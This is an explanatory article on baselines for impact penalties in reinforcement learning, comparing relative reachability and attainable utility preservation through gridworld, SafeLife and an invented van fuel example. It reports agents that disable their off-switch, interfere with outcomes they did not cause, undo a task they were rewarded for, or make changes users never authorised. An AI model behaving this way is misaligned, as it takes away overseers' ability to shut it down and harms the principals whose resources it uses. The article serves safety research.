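# Impact-measure baselines and an allowance for expected resource use

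## Impact penalties, and how ordinary wear differs from damage

An impact penalty lowers an AI agent's reward when the agent changes the world around it. Researchers proposed such penalties to discourage harm that nobody had thought to forbid. The designer picks a reference state, called the baseline, and the agent loses more reward the further the actual state is from it. But nearly every useful job also changes the world. Suppose an agent borrows a van from its principal (the person or organisation it acts for and whose resources it uses) and delivers a load across town. The van comes back with less fuel in the tank and a dent in the door. The principal expected only the loss of fuel, but the simplest penalty on change applies to both, because both are departures from how things were.

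Ordinary wear is the loss that comes from using a thing reasonably for its purpose, including the fuel a van burns as well as the rubber its tyres lose. Damage is loss that the job did not require, typically from a particular event such as backing into a post. The van-hire firm Europcar makes much the same distinction in its customer guide, between deterioration through normal use and the results of negligence, harsh treatment or impact.

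The usual baselines lead to a penalty that counts both the fuel and the dent, without distinguishing between them. A possible remedy is a baseline that already includes the consumption the task normally entails, so that the agent is penalized only for what goes beyond it. This could be called an "expected-use baseline". No published method seems to use that name, though some papers and forum threads come close to the idea. Whether it would separate wear from damage any better depends on how the existing penalties work, and those were developed to address a rather different concern.

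### Why penalise change at all

A reinforcement-learning agent learns from reward, a number it receives after each action, which a designer specifies for a particular job. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot whose task is to move a box across a room with a vase of water in the way. If the reward depends only on moving the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over, because going around it takes longer. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but would then need others for damaging the electrical sockets and the walls, and no such list is ever complete.

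Amodei and colleagues suggested penalising "change to the environment" in general, either by having the agent prefer ways of doing the job with few side effects or by giving it a limited "budget" of impact. There is reason to expect a general penalty to help, because people have already arranged their surroundings more or less to suit themselves, so an accidental change is more likely to make things worse than better. This is only true on average, and they conceded that a side effect everyone likes need not be avoided.

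Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, put the same thought in terms of two rewards. One covers what the designer wants from the task, which the designer can usually write down. The other covers how the designer wants the agent to treat everything else, and a penalty on change is a rough substitute for it.

Side effects are a concern with current agents. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and 15.2% of the runs included a change the user had not authorised. Researchers have mostly examined side effects in such agents at evaluation time, as *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes. Older reinforcement-learning work put a penalty for side effects into the reward, and the question of which baseline to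 use comes from that work.

### The penalised reward

At each time step $t$, the world is in a state $s_t$, which describes everything the designer's model tracks. The agent takes an action $a_t$, and $r(s_t, a_t)$ is its reward for the task. The agent's policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. One available action is the no-op, which has the same effect as switching the agent off for that step. A side effect is a change the agent causes that its task did not require.

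An impact penalty can only count changes that the state description captures. If a model of the van leaves out the door, the penalty will miss dents in the door. Amodei and colleagues gave the example of a spinning fan, which is a constant environment under one description and a constantly changing one under another.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, gave the agent this total reward at every step:

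$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

Here $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state. The deviation measure $d$ turns the gap between the actual state and the baseline state into a number, and the penalty weight $\beta$ (written $\lambda$ in some papers) sets how much that number counts against the task reward. Lindner and colleagues use an equivalent formula and say it covers most proposals in the literature.

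A designer can combine any baseline with any deviation measure. The baseline is the state the actual world is compared with, such as the world when the agent started or the world as it would now be had the agent done nothing. The measure sets the penalty for a given difference. The designer can therefore avoid penalizing the van's expected fuel use in two ways. The first is to include the lower fuel level in the baseline, so that a trip that burns the expected amount and harms nothing matches the baseline exactly, and any sensible measure returns zero. The second is to use a measure that ignores fuel, which works with any baseline. Only the first method can still penalize the agent for wasting fuel.

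Krakovna and colleagues used two examples to show what the formula has to achieve. In the first, an agent has to get from point A to point B as quickly as possible, and a vase on the shortest path will break if the agent walks into it. In the second, the agent has to make an omelette. Without a constraint, both agents will break something irreversibly, but the first can avoid the vase by taking slightly longer, whereas the second can't make an omelette without breaking eggs. A hard rule against irreversible change would rule out the omelette however much anyone wanted it. A penalty is more flexible because, with a suitable $\beta$, the penalty for breaking the vase is larger than the reward for saving a few seconds, while the penalty for breaking the eggs is smaller than the reward for making the omelette.

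The term $d$ does not mark the eggs as necessary. The agent is penalized for breaking them just as it would be for breaking the vase, and it goes ahead because the task reward $r$ is large enough to outweigh the penalty. Separating necessary from unnecessary breakage therefore depends on the size of $r$ and on a good choice of $\beta$. Lindner and colleagues warn that a weight that is too small does little to prevent side effects, while one that is too large suppresses effects the task requires.

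The choice of $d$ still matters a great deal. An obvious candidate is to penalize the agent if it can no longer return to the baseline state. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) use another kitchen example in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* to show why this fails. Breaking an egg and setting the kitchen on fire are both irreversible, so they get the same penalty. Worse, if a task requires one irreversible act, the agent then has no reason to avoid any others.

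### Two deviation measures

Relative reachability (RR), which Krakovna and colleagues proposed, deals with this by looking at every state instead of just one. It starts from the reachability of a state $y$ from a state $x$:

$$R(x; y) = \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

$N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor, at most 1, that makes distant states count as less reachable. With $\gamma_r = 1$, the undiscounted case, $R$ is simply the probability of ever getting to $y$ under the best policy for doing so. If nothing in the environment is random, that probability is 1 or 0. The deviation measure is then

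$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\ 0\big)$$

where $S$ is the set of all states. In words: take each state in turn, work out how much less reachable it is from where the agent has ended up than it would be from the baseline, count zero if it has become no less reachable, and average the results. Breaking a hundred vases puts many more states out of reach than breaking one, so it costs more. Undiscounted RR charges only for irreversible losses. The discounted version also charges for changes that the agent could undo, because undoing them takes time.

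Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, looked at goals instead of states. In attainable utility preservation (AUP), the designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1, R_2, \dots$ that have nothing in particular to do with the task; they can even be random. For each one the agent learns a value $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$, the discounted total it could go on to collect if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and from then on pursued $R_i$ as well as possible. Writing $\varnothing$ for the no-op, the penalty is

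$$\text{PENALTY}(s,a) = \sum_i \big|\,Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\,\big|$$

This adds up, over all the auxiliary goals, how much the action changes the agent's ability to achieve them compared with doing nothing for a step. The units of those goals are arbitrary, so the full AUP reward divides by a scale:

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{PENALTY}(s,a)}{\text{SCALE}(s)}, \qquad \text{SCALE}(s) = \sum_i Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)$$

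The no-op in these formulas gives AUP a built-in baseline. Krakovna and colleagues wrote the same idea as a deviation measure, the average of $|V_r(s'_t) - V_r(s_t)|$ over the auxiliary reward functions $r$, where $V_r$ is the best value attainable from a state. This form works with any baseline. If there is one auxiliary function for every state, and each gives a reward of 1 for reaching its state and 0 otherwise, the values $V_r$ become reachabilities and the two measures nearly coincide.

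The scaling had a side effect in the gridworlds (small grid-shaped test environments) where Turner and colleagues ran their experiments. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 and, in most of the grids, ended the episode. No auxiliary goal is attainable after an episode ends, so every $Q$ value drops to zero, PENALTY equals SCALE, and the agent's net reward for finishing is $1 - \lambda$. This penalty is for completing the task, so the agent could not avoid it by taking more care. With $\lambda$ above 1, the agent never finished by reaching the goal.

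RR and AUP also treat gains differently. RR as defined above uses a truncated difference, $\max(x, 0)$, which penalizes only losses relative to the baseline. AUP uses the absolute difference, $|x|$, which penalizes gains at the same rate. Turner and colleagues penalize gains to discourage the agent from avoiding shutdown, though they acknowledge that nobody minds an agent becoming better able to do what people want. Suppose someone will switch the agent off if it does nothing. An agent that disables the switch can then achieve far more of its auxiliary goals than the no-op would have allowed, and a truncated difference doesn't penalize that gain. In their test of this situation, the AUP agent left the switch alone, while a variant that penalized only decreases disabled it.

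Krakovna and colleagues point out that an absolute penalty also discourages improvements that people would welcome. They treat the choice between absolute and truncated differences as independent of the other design choices, so relative reachability (RR) with absolute differences and attainable utility preservation (AUP) with truncated ones are both valid options.

These penalties are hard to compute outside toy environments. Exact RR requires the reachability of every state from every other, which Krakovna and colleagues call intractable for anything more complex than a gridworld. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) raises another obstacle, which also applies to attainable utility. These measures require the agent to observe the state, but an advanced agent may work in open-ended environments that nobody can observe in full.

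### The van in numbers

The following example and its numbers are invented. It describes a van with only two properties, so the counting can be done by hand.

Fuel is a whole number from 0 to 20 and never rises, because the agent cannot refuel. The door is either intact or dented. It can be dented at any fuel level, even when the agent is stationary with an empty tank, and it is never repaired. The 21 fuel levels and two door conditions give 42 states.

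With $f$ units of fuel and an intact door, the van can still reach every fuel level from $f$ down to 0, with the door either intact or dented, which gives $2(f+1)$ states. Once the door is dented, it can reach only $f+1$ states. The van starts with 20 units and an intact door, so all 42 states are initially reachable.

The agent can idle or make the delivery in one of three ways: using the 8 units that the job needs (option A), taking a longer route that uses 14 (option B), or using 8 units but denting the door on the way (option C). The measure here is undiscounted RR, and the baseline is the starting state. The formula for the penalised reward applies a penalty at every step, but measuring once, at the end, keeps the arithmetic short. Option A leaves 12 units and an intact door, from which $2 \times 13 = 26$ of the 42 states are reachable, so 16 are lost.

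| Option | Fuel left | Door | States still reachable | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 20 | intact | 42 | 0 |
| A: use 8 units | 12 | intact | 26 | 16/42 ≈ 0.38 |
| B: use 14 units | 6 | intact | 14 | 28/42 ≈ 0.67 |
| C: use 8 units, dent the door | 12 | dented | 13 | 29/42 ≈ 0.69 |

Truncated and absolute differences give the same figures here because fuel only falls and dents only accumulate. No state ever becomes easier to reach than it was at the start, so the absolute version has no gains to penalize. RR at least puts A, B and C in some order. The cruder measure, based only on whether the agent can return to the starting state, would give all three the maximum penalty of 1, since burning a single unit of fuel already rules out a return to 20.

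The order is not very helpful, though. Option A is option C driven carefully, and its penalty is 16/42. By that comparison, over half of C's penalty, 16 parts in 29, is for fuel that the job needed. Raising $\beta$ increases the penalties for the dent and the careful trip by the same factor, so the proportion does not change.

In the comparison between B and C, the penalties for six wasted units of fuel and a dented door differ by only 1/42. Most principals would see a larger difference, but RR counts lost states without any information about which ones people care about. Lindner and colleagues describe a similar problem in a chemical plant. The penalty there depends on the mass of waste released, compared with a plant that is not running, so it favours a reaction that produces a small amount of toxic waste over one that produces a larger amount of harmless waste. Tuning the penalty's weight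 does not help, because a high weight keeps the plant idle and a lower one may let it release poison.

Using fuel also lowers the penalty for denting the door. A dent at fuel level $f$ makes $f+1$ states unreachable, one for each fuel level that could still occur with an intact door. The dent therefore adds 21/42 to the penalty if the van never leaves the car park, 13/42 on the 8-unit trip, and 7/42 on the 14-unit trip. If the job used the whole tank, the dent would add only 1/42 to the 40/42 penalty for fuel use.

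## The three standard baselines and what the first tests found

The penalties in the van example so far are based on comparing the van with its state when the agent took it over, with a full tank and an intact door. This starting-state baseline is the simplest of the three in common use. It looks reasonable here partly because only the agent changes anything in the example, whereas in most environments things also change without the agent. Researchers designed the other two baselines to handle such changes, but each introduced a new problem.

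One piece of notation covers all three. Write $s_t^{(k)}$ for the state the world would be in at time $t$ if the agent had followed its own policy for the first $k$ steps and taken the no-op ever since. The baseline state $s'_t$ is then one of these:

$$s'_t = s_0 \ \text{(starting state)} \qquad s'_t = s_t^{(0)} \ \text{(inaction)} \qquad s'_t = s_t^{(t-1)} \ \text{(stepwise inaction)}$$

### The starting state and the sushi belt

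To use the starting state as a baseline, the designer only has to store $s_0$. But the agent is then penalized for any irreversible change since that state, even one it didn't cause. Turner and colleagues give the example of a clock, whose hands move without the agent's involvement. Penalizing the agent for that movement gives it a reason to stop the clock.

Krakovna and colleagues built a gridworld to test for this incentive. A conveyor belt moves a dish of sushi one square to the right after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry person eats the sushi when it reaches the end. The agent earns a reward for reaching a goal square. It can go through the square with the sushi, which takes the dish off the belt, or take an equally long route that leaves the dish alone. Once the person has eaten, the agent can no longer reach any state with an uneaten dish, and the starting-state baseline penalizes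 it for the loss. The agent avoids this penalty by taking the sushi off the belt before the person can eat it. This is interference, which means stopping a change that the agent did not cause in order to lower its own penalty.

The van example has a similar problem. If the principal drives the van at weekends, the agent is penalized for the principal's fuel use as well as its own, so it could lower its penalty by hiding the keys.

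### Inaction and the rescued vase

The inaction baseline is the world as it would now be if the agent had done nothing since the start. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent receives no penalty for the empty plate. Doing nothing can mean that nobody ever switched the agent on, or that the agent was on and took the no-op action at every step. Krakovna and colleagues used the second version.

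Their next gridworld has a vase on the belt. The vase breaks if it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. In the baseline, where the agent does nothing, the vase breaks. Rescuing it therefore makes the actual world differ from the baseline, and the agent is penalized at every step for as long as the vase survives. Because the reward comes only once, the agent does best to collect it, then put the vase back on the belt and let it break, so that the world matches the baseline again. This is called offsetting, and it undoes the rescue the designer wanted.

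### Stepwise inaction and delayed effects

Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to stop this. It branches off from the previous state instead of the first one, so it compares each action with doing nothing at that step. Once the vase is off the belt, it stays off if the agent does nothing, so the baseline contains an intact vase and the penalty stops. Each action incurs a penalty once, on the same step as any reward for it, and doing nothing never incurs one.

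They also read each baseline as an assumption about how people have arranged the world to suit themselves, since that arrangement was the original reason for penalizing change. The starting-state baseline assumes that people have arranged the world as the agent first finds it. The inaction baseline assumes that they have set up the processes already running, including the belt. The stepwise inaction baseline assumes that they keep adjusting those processes in response to what the agent does.

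The new fault concerns delayed effects. Suppose the agent puts a vase on the belt. One step later the vase is intact, as it would have been had the agent done nothing, so there is little to penalize. By the time the vase falls off the end, it would fall whether or not the agent acted on that step, so the baseline already includes the broken vase and the agent receives almost no penalty for breaking it.

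The remedy is an inaction rollout. From the actual state and from the baseline state, the agent simulates a run of no-ops and compares where the two runs lead. In one run the vase goes over the edge, and in the other it does not. Krakovna and colleagues replaced the value of a state with a weighted average over its rollout:

$$RV_x(s_t) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\, V_x\big(s_{t+k}^{(t)}\big)$$

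Here $V_x$ is the quantity the deviation measure compares, such as how reachable state $x$ is (for RR) or how well the agent could do on auxiliary goal $x$ (for AUP). The discount factor $\gamma$ gives later time steps less weight, and the factor $1-\gamma$ makes the weights add up to 1. The measure uses differences in $RV_x$. Turner and colleagues had compared the two rollouts at only one future time step, which is easier to compute but misses anything that happens later.

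A worked example in their paper shows how much a comparison without rollouts can miss. An agent has two time steps in which to disable its off-switch, and the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step that the agent stays on. Under that goal, disabling the switch immediately has a value of $1/(1-\gamma)$. Waiting a step has a value of $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next one. The difference is 1, whereas a comparison with actually being off gives $1/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.996$, the default in their experiments, the agent therefore receives a penalty of 1 when it should receive 250.

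### The gridworld experiments

Krakovna and colleagues tested each baseline with RR, AUP, and a cruder measure based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline state. They tried the reachability measures with and without discounting, and RR and AUP with both truncated and absolute differences.

The agents learned by tabular Q-learning, which keeps a separate value estimate for every state-action pair and so works only in very small worlds. They explored less and less over the first 9,000 episodes and stopped exploring for the last 1,000. Each world also had a performance score, hidden from the agent, that recorded whether it had done the job safely. The researchers rescaled this score so that 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 the unsafe one, and averaged it over 20 random seeds. For each penalty and each world they tried eight values of $\beta$ from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one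 with the highest score.

In a third gridworld, used alongside the sushi and vase ones, a box stands between the agent and its goal. If the agent takes the shortest route, it pushes the box down into a corner and can't get it out again. A slightly longer route has the agent push the box to the right, where it can still be moved back.

| World | Deviation measure | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
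|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | RR, AUP | interferes | safe | safe |
| Sushi | return to baseline only | safe | safe | safe |
| Vase | undiscounted: return only, truncated RR | safe | safe | safe |
| Vase | discounted: return only, RR | safe | offsets | safe |
| Vase | truncated AUP | safe | sometimes offsets | safe |
| Vase | absolute RR, absolute AUP | safe | offsets | safe |
| Box | RR, AUP | safe | safe | safe |
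| Box | return to baseline only | corners the box | corners the box | corners the box |

The crude measure passes the sushi test by accident. The agent cannot return to the starting state whatever it does, so the penalty is always at its maximum and doesn't affect the route. The measure fails in the box world for the same reason, since pushing the box in either direction incurs the maximum penalty.

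An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi world and 0.98 in the vase world. The penalty itself caused the bad behaviour in those two worlds, so they test whether a penalty does harm. Only the box world, where the unpenalized agent scored 0, tests whether a penalty can prevent bad behaviour. Stepwise inaction passed all three tests with either RR or AUP. One combination with plain inaction also passed all three, using undiscounted, truncated RR. It avoided offsetting because taking a vase off a belt is reversible and therefore carries no penalty under that measure, so the agent had nothing to offset.

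These tests took place under favourable conditions. The researchers chose $\beta$ by looking at the hidden score, which a designer who has not foreseen a side effect cannot do, and they gave the agent a perfect model of the effects of every no-op. They call the test worlds simplistic and describe avoiding these faults as a bare minimum.

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small gridworlds, using 30 randomly generated auxiliary reward functions. The agent earned 1 for finishing its task and lost 2 if it caused the side effect that the world was designed to test, though it couldn't observe this penalty. In one world it could wedge a crate in a corner, in another it could bump into a person pacing back and forth, and in a third it could disable an off-switch. The fourth was the vase on the belt, borrowed from Krakovna and colleagues. In the fifth, the agent could stop a pallet on its way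 to someone waiting for it.

Full AUP, with stepwise inaction, absolute differences and nine-step rollouts, got the best outcome in all five tests. The researchers then changed one design choice at a time. With the inaction baseline, the agent failed only the vase test, by putting the vase back. With the starting-state baseline, it blocked the pallet and disabled the off-switch. A version that learned without a model of the world, and therefore without rollouts, failed only the off-switch test, for the reason given in the worked case above. RR, run with an inaction baseline and truncated differences, failed both the vase and off-switch tests. The researchers expected RR to pass all five with AUP's baseline and absolute differences. If so, the baseline and the treatment of gains matter more in these tests than whether the penalty is based on states or goals.

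About five random goals were enough in the crate world, even though none had anything to do with crates. Turner and colleagues took this to mean that the ability to achieve one goal tends to rise and fall with the ability to achieve others. Fuel seems a clear example, since an empty tank rules out nearly everything one could want to do with a van. If so, a random set of goals would pick up fuel consumption very reliably, whether or not the fuel was needed.

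The two papers agree about which baseline produces which fault. They are not fully independent, since each includes ideas from the other, and both used worlds with a single temptation.

### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) offered a harder test. SafeLife is a game on a grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their eight neighbours are alive, following the rules of Conway's Game of Life. The agent earns points for building patterns in marked squares or for removing red cells. Green patterns don't affect its score, and many are so fragile that a careless agent destroys them just by passing through. Some levels also have "spawners", which produce new cells at random.

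SafeLife scores side effects against an inaction baseline. It compares where the green cells are at the end of an episode with where they would have been without the agent. Inaction can have many outcomes because of randomness and chaos, so SafeLife samples 1,000 states with the agent's actions and 1,000 without, and compares the two distributions. Wainwright and Eckersley meant this score for testing only, because an agent trained on it would learn to do well on that particular test. For training, they found a drawback in every baseline and called the choice "very much an unsolved problem". The ordinary agents they trained did their tasks well but caused large side effects.

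A year later, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) applied AUP to SafeLife in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, using one auxiliary goal instead of 30. They had the agent act at random for 100,000 steps, trained a neural network to compress each observation into one number, and used that number as the auxiliary reward. This reward contained no information specific to green cells. They then trained agents with and without the AUP penalty on four tasks.

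The reduction in side effects varied by task. In the easiest building task, AUP agents caused 27.8% of the side effects that unpenalized agents did. In a version with more green cells, they caused 63% and earned less reward. In the task with spawners, they caused 39% and earned 11% more reward than unpenalized agents. In the removal task, the penalty prevented only about a quarter of the side effects.

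For comparison, the researchers trained agents with a penalty on cells that differed from their initial values, which is a starting-state baseline with a simple measure. In the three tasks where nothing moves unless disturbed, these agents kept side effects low, in two cases lower than AUP did, but gave up some reward. When spawners were present, they usually earned no reward and wandered erratically. A starting-state baseline penalizes the agent for every cell a spawner produces, so this is roughly where one would expect it to fail.

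This evidence comes from far larger and less predictable worlds than the early gridworlds, but it has limits. Turner and colleagues tested the agents on the same levels they had trained on, and AUP's performance varied a good deal with the choice of levels. In a separate set of runs on the easiest task, the same settings left just over half of the side effects in place instead of 27.8%. At high penalty weights, the agent stopped moving. The penalty also compared one action with one no-op, without rollouts, so these tests provide little evidence about delayed effects.

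Other researchers also moved to SafeLife. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) gives as its reason that earlier work had mostly stayed in gridworlds small enough for tabular methods. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner looked back on both AUP studies. He claimed to have a way of reducing an agent's impact, but said he had no approach that reliably stops agents from seeking power.

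### Where stepwise inaction fails

Stepwise inaction did best in the early tests, but the tests left out some ordinary situations. Suppose an agent has to go to the shop and opens the front door. With rollouts, it is penalized at that moment for whatever the open door may lead to, including strangers walking in. One step later, the baseline already includes the open door. Closing the door doesn't cancel the earlier penalty, and may add another if the measure uses absolute differences, so the agent leaves it open.

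A driving example shows the same fault with higher stakes. An agent is driving on a straight road toward a red light, where a pedestrian is crossing. Once the agent accelerates, the car keeps its speed by default, so the rollout predicts that it will run the light and hit the pedestrian. The agent receives the penalty for this predicted collision immediately, whether or not it later brakes. After that, the collision is part of the baseline, so hitting the pedestrian adds no further penalty, while braking departs from the baseline. Under plain inaction, the car would still be parked and the pedestrian unhurt, so stopping at the light would keep the world closer to the baseline.

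Another example is an agent that is building a nuclear power station. The reactor is complete and will soon start up, but the safety systems are missing. If work stops now, the plant will release radiation, so the baseline includes the release. Adding the safety systems therefore counts as a large impact if the measure uses absolute differences. If it uses truncated differences, it penalizes neither adding them nor leaving them out.

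None of the three baselines gives the agent a reason to undo its own effects. Stepwise inaction removed that reason on purpose, because undoing was the fault in the vase world. But closing a door and putting a vase back on a belt are both offsetting. They differ in whether the effect being undone was the point of the task or a by-product, and none of the baselines contains that information. A designer can partly address this with a hybrid, an inaction baseline that restarts whenever the agent earns a reward. After the agent rescues the vase, the baseline then contains a safe vase, while a door opened on the way to the shop still counts against the agent until it gets there.

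A different problem arises when the no-op itself would be disastrous. The agent can then cause lesser harms without penalty, or treat the disaster as the neutral choice. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment means a crash. Since a crash would spill the coffee in the car anyway, the agent is not penalized for spilling it. Wainwright and Eckersley note that an agent that uses its last no-op as the standard for harmlessness may conclude that taking its hands off the wheel is the least disruptive action. Krakovna and colleagues suggest following the road as a better default, though this is difficult to define without reference to the task.

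*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) reviews a forward-looking variant called the future-inaction baseline. In state $s_t$, the agent predicts how the world will be $\tau$ steps from now if it stops acting immediately, and compares that with how the world will be at the same moment if it takes one more action and then stops. This is stepwise inaction with the rollout built in, and it doesn't require a counterfactual past. However, the baseline still predicts a crash for the car on the bend, and the same problem arises in any task that is dangerous to interrupt. The designer also has to choose a $\tau$ long enough to catch delayed effects.

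Naiff and Goel also consider an intermediate option, in which the agent plans its next $\tau$ steps as a whole and compares that plan with doing nothing for $\tau$ steps. Within that window the agent has a reason to tidy up after itself, so it would close the door before leaving. It might also undo something useful, but they think a short window limits the harm. Reversing an old change is more dangerous, because other people may have made decisions that depend on it.

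### What each baseline charges for fuel

The van can now make its trip step by step, with the same invented numbers as before. It burns one unit at each of eight steps, and the measure is undiscounted RR. The penalties simply add up, with no discount for later steps. After $k$ steps the van has lost $2k$ of its 42 states. It burns nothing while idle, so the starting-state and inaction baselines are both the same full tank, and each charges the whole gap again at every step:

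$$\sum_{k=1}^{8}\frac{2k}{42} = \frac{72}{42} \approx 1.71$$

The penalty counts the first unit eight times and the last unit once. Under stepwise inaction, the baseline van has one more unit than the actual van, so the penalty is 2/42 per step and 16/42 for the trip. Rollouts make no difference because an idle van stays as it is.

| Trip, ending on delivery | Starting state or inaction | Stepwise inaction |
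|---|---|---|
| A: 8 units | 72/42 ≈ 1.71 | 16/42 ≈ 0.38 |
| B: 14 units | 210/42 = 5.00 | 28/42 ≈ 0.67 |
| C: 8 units, dent on the last step | 85/42 ≈ 2.02 | 29/42 ≈ 0.69 |
| C: 8 units, dent on the first step | 204/42 ≈ 4.86 | 29/42 ≈ 0.69 |

Because the penalty applies at every step, the totals depend on when damage happens. A dent on the first step adds 132/42 to the careful trip, while the same dent on the last step adds 13/42, so an agent that is going to scrape a gatepost gets a lower penalty if it does so on arrival. The long route gets a larger penalty than a trip with either dent, because over fourteen steps the gap has longer to grow and is counted more times. If the van then stands in a car park while the agent stays on duty, option A keeps adding 16/42 per step for fuel already burned.

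Stepwise inaction has none of these oddities. Its totals match the single end-of-trip measurement in the earlier table and do not depend on when the dent happens. A starting-state baseline can achieve the same by penalizing only growth in the gap. Naiff and Goel describe a 2022 proposal by Griffin and colleagues that works this way, with a total that depends only on the final state.

Neither repair exempts the fuel that the job needs. Both reduce the penalty for option A from 72/42 to 16/42, but no further, because a van that has done nothing, whether for one step or since the start, has burned no fuel. Undiscounted, truncated RR doesn't help either, although it performed well with plain inaction in the vase world. It penalizes only irreversible changes, and burning fuel is irreversible.

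The early experiments could hardly have shown this, because the agent had no stock of anything to use up in the gridworlds of Krakovna and colleagues or Turner and colleagues, or in SafeLife, where it can create and destroy cells any number of times. Sushi does disappear in one of the gridworlds, but a person eats it, and the agent doesn't need it for its task.

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) built a world with a consumable in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*. A toy train runs on a track and stops after ten steps unless someone gives it a new battery. The agent can fetch a battery and put it in, but nobody replaces the batteries it takes. In the easy version, the agent earns reward for keeping the train running and for standing at a purple door. In the hard version, the task reward covers only the door, although the principal also wants the train to run.

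They tested RR with an inaction baseline, and also a penalty on any departure from the starting state. Both penalties counted battery use as a side effect. Neither agent kept the train going in the hard version, where no reward offset the penalty, and both succeeded in the easy version only when the penalty weight was small. They did not test stepwise inaction, but it would also have penalized using the battery, though only once.

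Shah and colleagues' own method solved both versions. It infers what people want from how they left the world before the agent arrived. One of the two batteries was gone and the train was still running, so the method inferred that the previous user wanted a working train. It also inferred that she wanted fewer batteries, since one missing battery is almost equally good evidence for either preference.

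## The case for charging all change and letting the task reward pay for it

The problem in the toy-train experiment may have been the baseline, which counted the use of a battery the job needed, or it may have been the reward. In the hard version, the principal wanted the train to run, but the reward left that out, so nothing offset the penalty for using the battery. If the reward was at fault, a baseline needs no allowance for normal consumption. The penalty should apply to every change the agent causes, and the designer should make the task reward large enough to outweigh the penalty for the changes the job needs.

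### What the baseline is for

Krakovna and colleagues gave the reasoning behind this view in their 2020 paper on future tasks. They take the baseline to represent what happens by default. It filters out changes that the agent didn't cause, so that the agent has no reason to interfere with them. The baseline need not be safe or a good way of doing the job. Bad things can happen by default, but they don't count as the agent's side effects.

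On this account, the right baseline is the idle van with its full tank. A baseline with eight units already missing would count fuel the agent burned as fuel that would have disappeared anyway, which defeats the purpose of having a baseline. It would also require someone to work out what should happen on each job, whereas the same idle-van baseline can be used for every job.

Lindner and colleagues want the baseline to be a safe policy, one under which the agent harms neither its surroundings nor itself, rather than the default of doing nothing. The two baselines differ for a car on a motorway, where doing nothing means a crash. They are the same for a parked van, because standing still is both safe and the default, so neither baseline includes burned fuel.

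There is also a reason to penalize fuel use itself. Krakovna and colleagues argue that side effects matter because the principal may later want other tasks done in the same place. A van with 12 units left cannot do a job that needs 16, even if the first trip was necessary. Turner and colleagues describe reward design as a repeated game in which designers see what the agent does, correct the reward and try again. If the van takes the first load to the wrong address, the fuel it burned is no longer available for the second attempt.

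The 2020 paper turns this into an auxiliary reward for remaining able to do future tasks. If nothing in the environment is random, the agent receives this amount at time step $T$:

$$\frac{\beta\, w_T}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} \gamma^{\max(n_i,\,n'_i)}$$

Each future task is to reach some state $i$, and the paper makes every state in $S$ equally likely to be the goal. The goal is $n_i$ steps from the actual state and $n'_i$ steps from the baseline state, which is where things would stand if the agent had done nothing since the start. The agent gains nothing by being closer to the goal than the baseline is, but it loses something by being further away. In such environments the incentives are the same as under relative reachability (RR). The factor $w_T$ is 1 when the current task ends and $1-\gamma$ at every step before that.

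One of the paper's tests includes changes that the task makes unavoidable. In Soko-coin, a variant of the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, the agent earns 1 for each coin it collects, and the coin then disappears for good. The agent reaches the coins sooner if it pushes the boxes in its way into positions from which it can't retrieve them. An auxiliary reward for being able to return to the starting state did not change this behaviour. The agent lost that reward when it collected its first coin, and then stranded every box, two in the smaller version of the puzzle and three in the larger. The future-task agent stranded none in the smaller version and still collected all the coins. In the larger version the exact calculation ran out of memory, and an agent using a neural-network approximation stranded about one box per episode.

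Taking a coin here is like breaking an egg for the omelette. It rules out some future tasks, but the reward of 1 makes up for that. Stranding a box rules out other tasks, and the few steps it saves don't make up for them. The result supports penalizing all change and letting the task reward offset the penalty, though the test is easier than the van example. The number of coins is fixed, so the agent can't waste any, and each coin brings its own reward, whereas burning fuel earns nothing by itself.

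### The weights that work for the van

How large must the task reward be? In the van example, whose numbers are invented, let finishing the delivery be worth $r$, and let option C, the trip that dents the door, save time worth a further $g$. Measured once at the end, or step by step with stepwise inaction, the careful trip (option A) has a charge of 16/42 and C has a charge of 29/42. The agent prefers A to idling if $r$ exceeds $16\beta/42$. It prefers A to C if the extra charge for the dent, $13\beta/42$, exceeds $g$. Together these give

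$$\frac{42g}{13} < \beta < \frac{42r}{16}$$

With $r = 10$ and $g = 2$, any weight from about 6.5 to 26 gets the load delivered and the door home intact. The top of that range is four times the bottom, so a designer with only a rough idea of the right weight could easily choose one that works.

This works without a forecast of fuel use. Option B, the 14-unit detour, earns the same reward as A but incurs a larger charge, so any positive weight rules it out. Every unit also adds to the charge, by about 0.48 at $\beta = 10$, so an agent that found a 7-unit route would have a reason to take it. It would lose that reason if the first eight units were exempt.

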